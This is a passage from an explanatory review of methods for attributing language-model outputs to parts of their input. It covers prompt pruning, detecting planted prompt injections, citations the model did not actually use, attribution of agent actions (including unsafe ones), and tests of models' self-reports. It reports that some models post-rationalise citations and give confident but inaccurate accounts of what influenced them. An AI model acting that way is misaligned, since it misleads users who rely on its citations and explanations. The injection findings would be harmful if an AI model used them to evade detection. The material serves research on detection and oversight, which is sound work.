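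Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to improve the model's answers. They had the model answer each question again from a pruned prompt, based on the 2 to 16 highest-scoring sentences for HotpotQA and the 8 to 128 highest-scoring for Natural Questions, and average accuracy rose on both datasets. Shortening a prompt this way takes a lot of compute, because getting the scores requires a first answer and 256 further runs.

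Both experiments compared the selected sentences only with the complete documents. Part of the benefit could therefore come from giving the model less text, and a method that takes less compute, such as selecting the sentences closest in meaning to the question, might work as well. The discarded text may also have been relevant even if the model does well without it, because it may overlap with the selected text, as the passages did in Trinh and colleagues' test.

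The third task was to find prompt injections.

| Model and type of planted text | Prompts | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, instructions written by hand | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, string of characters found by automated search | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, instructions wrapped in text found by automated search | 91 | 99% | 100% |

Together these come to about 95%, mostly because of the largest test. At least one of the misses may have been a correct attribution. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite ranked the planted string below a sentence about a protester who burned himself to death. The model also refused when the string was absent, so the sentence was probably the real cause.

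In everyday use, some sentence will rank first in every document, even if no one has planted text in it. A high rank is therefore a reason to read that sentence, but not evidence of an attack. All the prompts in these tests contained planted text, so the tests don't measure the false alarm rate.

### Correct citations the model didn't use

Many AI systems add citations to their answers, and readers can easily mistake these for attributions. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. They call it faithful if the model also received that document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In Worledge and colleagues' terms, a faithful citation both corroborates and contributes.

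A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany might answer from memory, then look for a document that agrees and cite it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The citation would look the same if the model had taken the answer from the document.

To look for post-rationalisation, they tested Command R+, a Cohere model designed to answer from documents and cite them. They took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase had no factual context there, so if the model cited the altered document, they took this as a sign that it was matching words.

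| Document that received the phrase | Model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The percentages cover cases where the new answer contained the same phrase, which happened 63–70% of the time. The 57% figure is the share of altered documents that the model cited, so the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be much lower than the "up to 57%" that Wallat and colleagues conclude. A relevant document with the phrase added may also give the statement some real support, particularly if the rest of the document is about the same subject. Wallat and colleagues point out that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, which they didn't check. Still, the result is good evidence that this model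 will cite a document for a statement it had already made without that document.

For a simple question, it may not matter whether the model used the page it cites, as long as the page contains the fact. Wallat and colleagues are more concerned about law and medicine, where a reader may struggle to judge whether a complicated document supports a conclusion and may rely on the citation as a record of how the model reached it. Deleting the cited document won't always show whether the model used it, because the model may have been able to reach the same answer another way.

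### What people have tried

Few of these experiments involved people using attributions, but *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied users of a tool that lets them decide how to divide a prompt into segments. The tool removes segments in many combinations and estimates a Shapley value for each segment.

In CafGa's worked example, a model has to decide whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who doesn't want raw meat. Scores for whole sentences pointed to the right part of the prompt, but didn't show whether the response depended on tartare being the only dish. When the user separated out the phrase "signature and only dish", it got a high score. CafGa's measure of how well the scores match the effects of adding and removing text rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

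In the first part of the study, ten people used CafGa to explain a model's answers on five kinds of task. Those without machine learning experience rated its ease of use at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for the others. Both groups thought it helped them understand the model, with average ratings of 6.3 and 5.8. Four experts then compared these explanations with those from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP. They chose the human-made explanation as the most helpful 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%.

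Boyle and colleagues' sample was small, with four people each making ten choices based on what seemed helpful. People may prefer explanations whose segments match their own idea of a good reason, even if the model worked differently. The study didn't measure whether the explanations helped anyone predict the model's answers or catch its errors.

There is good evidence that attributions can help software check a model's answers, but very little that they help people. A more informative study would give people long documents with a mix of right and wrong answers, show one group real attribution scores and another group random highlighting, and count the wrong answers each group caught. The random highlighting is important because any highlighting encourages people to read some sentences more carefully.

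### Finding the step behind an agent's action

An AI agent works in steps, and each step's prompt includes a record of the earlier ones. When an agent does something unexpected, the cause may be the user's instruction, a web page, the agent's stored notes or the output of a tool. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,351 records of agents at work, with up to 97 components each. For one action in each record, they labelled the earlier step mainly responsible for it.

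The table shows how often each of two methods, leave-one-out and incremental scoring, ranked the labelled step first in these records. Incremental scoring starts with an empty record, adds the steps in order, and scores each step by how much it raises the action's log-probability.

| Type of action | Records | Incremental scoring | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
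| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

In 511 of these records, the labelled step came immediately before the action. Someone who always blamed the previous step would therefore be right 37.9% of the time, slightly more often than incremental scoring.

Leave-one-out did much worse when the cause was further back. For unsafe actions, it ranked the labelled step first in 85.2% of cases when that step came immediately before the action, and in 36.8% when other steps came between them. When an agent was carrying out the user's task and the labelled step was further back, leave-one-out found it 12.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for incremental scoring. Repeated information could explain this difference. By the time an agent acts, its notes and tool calls often restate what the user wanted, so deleting the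 original instruction has little effect, while incremental scoring credits the instruction because it came first.

These accuracies measure agreement with annotators' labels, which language models helped to write and people reviewed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some records have other plausible explanations. If a malicious web page is labelled as the cause of an unsafe action that the agent would have taken anyway, a method that correctly gives the page a low score is marked wrong. To settle such cases, researchers would have to change the labelled step and run the agent again.

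### Asking the model whether a hint mattered

Asking the model why it gave a response is simpler than any of these methods, but its answer may leave out something that influenced it. Researchers often test these answers by planting a hint in the prompt, because they can remove the hint and see whether the response changes. *Did the Model Use That?* found that most frontier models rarely credited a suggestion that had influenced them.

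Karvonen and colleagues ran two such tests. In one, a user asked whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong and added an opinion. In the other, a multiple-choice question came with a hint, such as a professor's view or a tick beside one option. In every test case, the model's response agreed with the hint. In half of the cases the hint had changed the model's answer, and in the other half the model would usually have given the same answer without it. The researchers then asked the model whether removing the hint would change its answer.

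They also trained the models to answer "yes" or "no" to claims about their own responses, using roughly 40,000 claims from CHIVE, none of which came from these tests. The table shows how often each model answered "yes".

| Model | User's opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | Hint mattered | Hint didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
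| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |

Before training, the small model always said that the user's opinion had mattered and the large one always said that it hadn't, so neither model's answers contained any information about whether it had. Training helped both, though the large model still missed most of the cases where the opinion mattered. On new claims from CHIVE, both trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that read the same conversations.

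The small model's reports also depended on how the researchers asked. Without training, it always agreed that removing the user's opinion would change its answer, but when they asked why it had given that answer, it mentioned the opinion about 1% of the time.

Training the models to write full explanations worked less well than training them to answer "yes" or "no". The large model's accuracy at crediting a hint only when it had mattered rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but the small model learned to credit the hint whether or not it had mattered. Karvonen and colleagues also gave the explanations to other AI models that were predicting the effects of edits. This improved the predictions of weak models but worsened those of strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

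### Whether models have special access to their own causes

A person can sometimes report a reason that nobody else could observe. To test whether a model can do the same, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves, and also trained each on the same number of claims about the other. If a model could draw on its own internal state, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but neither model had this advantage.

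Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Belinda Li and others that did find an advantage, using the same two models and planted hints. They suggest that such effects may be fragile, or that a model needs more training data to show them on varied conversations. Until someone resolves this, users have no clear reason to give a model's account of itself more weight than one from another capable model that has read the same conversation.

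### Either input or both

A harder question for a model in cases like the meeting examples is whether either note alone was enough for its response or it needed both. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, from September 2026, tests something close to this on ten models that take text and images. Each model answered a question using two inputs and said what it would have answered from each input alone. The researchers then ran the models on each input alone to check.

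| Task | "Either was enough", stated | Observed | "Both were needed", stated | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres, from a plot summary and a poster | 28.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% | 38.0% |
| Parity of a function, from text and a picture | 92.6% | 80.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Maximum flow in a network, from text and a picture | 88.3% | 54.6% | 2.1% | 10.9% |
| Driving questions, from two sets of camera views | 41.3% | 59.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% |

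The models understated how often they needed both inputs on every task. On the film task, they most often said that the plot summary alone was enough (48.8%, compared with 25.5% observed). In the parity and network tasks, the text and the picture contain the same information, so either should have been enough, but often only one was because the models couldn't always read the answer from the picture. Their reports described what should have been sufficient instead of what was sufficient for them, which is closer to a justification than to a causal explanation.

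The models also underestimated how often an input they hadn't seen would change their answer. Given only the summary or the poster, they typically predicted that the other would change their list of genres about 10% of the time, but it did so about 70% of the time. The prompt may have encouraged the low predictions, since it included a remark that repeating the current answer was fine if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed that remark for two of the models, the typical prediction rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still well below the actual rate.

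These experiments removed a whole text, image or set of camera views, so models might do better or worse when a prompt contains two notes. The table also compares overall rates, so a model could match the observed rate and still be wrong about many individual questions.

### The case for self-report and the case against it

Self-report requires only one extra question, and it works on models whose owners don't reveal probabilities. It can also identify causes that aren't in any one segment, such as tone or something the user left out. Some reports are informative. On the driving questions, when the reports identified one set of camera views as the source of an answer, that set contained the relevant evidence 97.3% of the time. On the film task, when the reports indicated that one input wasn't enough, adding the other changed the answer 77.6% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues also cite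 a more favourable 2026 study by Mayne and others, in which models' explanations of their decisions about tables of data helped to predict their other decisions.

A reader can't tell the good reports from the bad ones. The models whose warnings of insufficient input were usually right gave those warnings in only 13.9% of the film cases where they should have. The reasoning a model writes before its answer can mislead in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues describe a test in which Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

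A self-report is therefore most useful as a suggestion about which edit to try, but plausible suggestions are easy to get without one. Karvonen and colleagues took four puzzling behaviours whose causes other researchers had found with a natural-language autoencoder. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. For each behaviour, the cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Finding out which guess is right requires an experiment. For the random-number function, this meant renaming two parameters and sampling 30 more responses.
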